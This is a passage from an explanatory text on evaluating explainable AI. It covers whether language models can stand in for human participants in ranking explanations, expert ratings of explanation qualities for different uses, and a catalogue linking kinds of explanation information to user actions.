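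Only one of the five experiments tested decisions made with an AI's advice. People had predicted incomes most accurately when they saw the AI's advice with similar examples, less accurately without AI, and least accurately with a heatmap-style explanation. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order, one had a tie, and nine swapped one pair, which gave a correlation of 0.5. Depending on the pair, such a model could have led a developer to conclude that no AI was better than AI with examples. The experiment also had no condition that showed the AI's advice without an explanation, so even a perfect match would not isolate the effect of the explanations. In a related task with short biographies, the models did so well without help that Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results.

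All 14 models had positive correlations on the income task, which would be unlikely if they had ranked the conditions independently at random. But the models learned from similar text, so they may share biases, and the published results may be in some models' training data. Kenny and colleagues also calculate that about 100 responses are enough to make most of a model's rankings stable, but more responses cannot correct a model that consistently ranks explanations differently from people. A stricter test would have models rank explanations before anyone runs the human experiment.

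### Choosing a test that fits the use

A substitute test can also fail by measuring the wrong quality. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation. Each person rated the qualities for several uses of an AI system, such as supporting a decision, learning about a subject or auditing the model.

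For decision support, the highest-rated quality of an explanation was reflecting how certain the AI is, at 4.31 out of 5. For auditing, it was faithfulness, at 4.66. Completeness, or covering everything the AI uses, scored 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for decision support. Among the experts, priorities differed significantly between uses but not between five fields, which ranged from medicine to hiring. This suggests that a test designed for one kind of use might work in several fields.

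Liao and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, argue that simplified tasks should follow from these priorities. If a doctor needs to know when to distrust a prediction, people in a proxy task should judge from the explanation whether the prediction is uncertain. Forward simulation does not measure this. An automatic score could instead compare the uncertainty that an explanation conveys with how often the model is wrong. Compactness ranked last for decision support, at 3.09. It is close to sparsity, which Doshi-Velez and Kim used as an example of an automatic score.

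The ratings are only opinions about what would help. They are a reasonable source of ideas for tests, but each test would still need to be compared with real decisions.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, ask developers to name the specific action that an explanation should support. They showed nine doctors and five teachers mock-ups of AI systems and asked what they would do with the information. From the interviews, they compiled a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Most of the actions are mental, such as comparing the AI's output with what one already knows. Others take place in the program or in the outside world, such as requesting more data or phoning a pharmacist. Participants most often mentioned information from outside the model, such as medical guidelines and school standards.

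One example is a system that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. Its developers might expect a risk score to change which reports workers choose, and then check whether it does. If workers use the score mainly to discuss cases with colleagues, a test in which each person decides alone will miss that use, and the developers may need to change both the test and the explanation.

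A claim about usefulness can be refuted if it names the action that should follow, but observing that action is not enough to confirm the claim. A welfare worker might change her mind after seeing a risk score, as the developers intended, and then leave out the child who was in danger.
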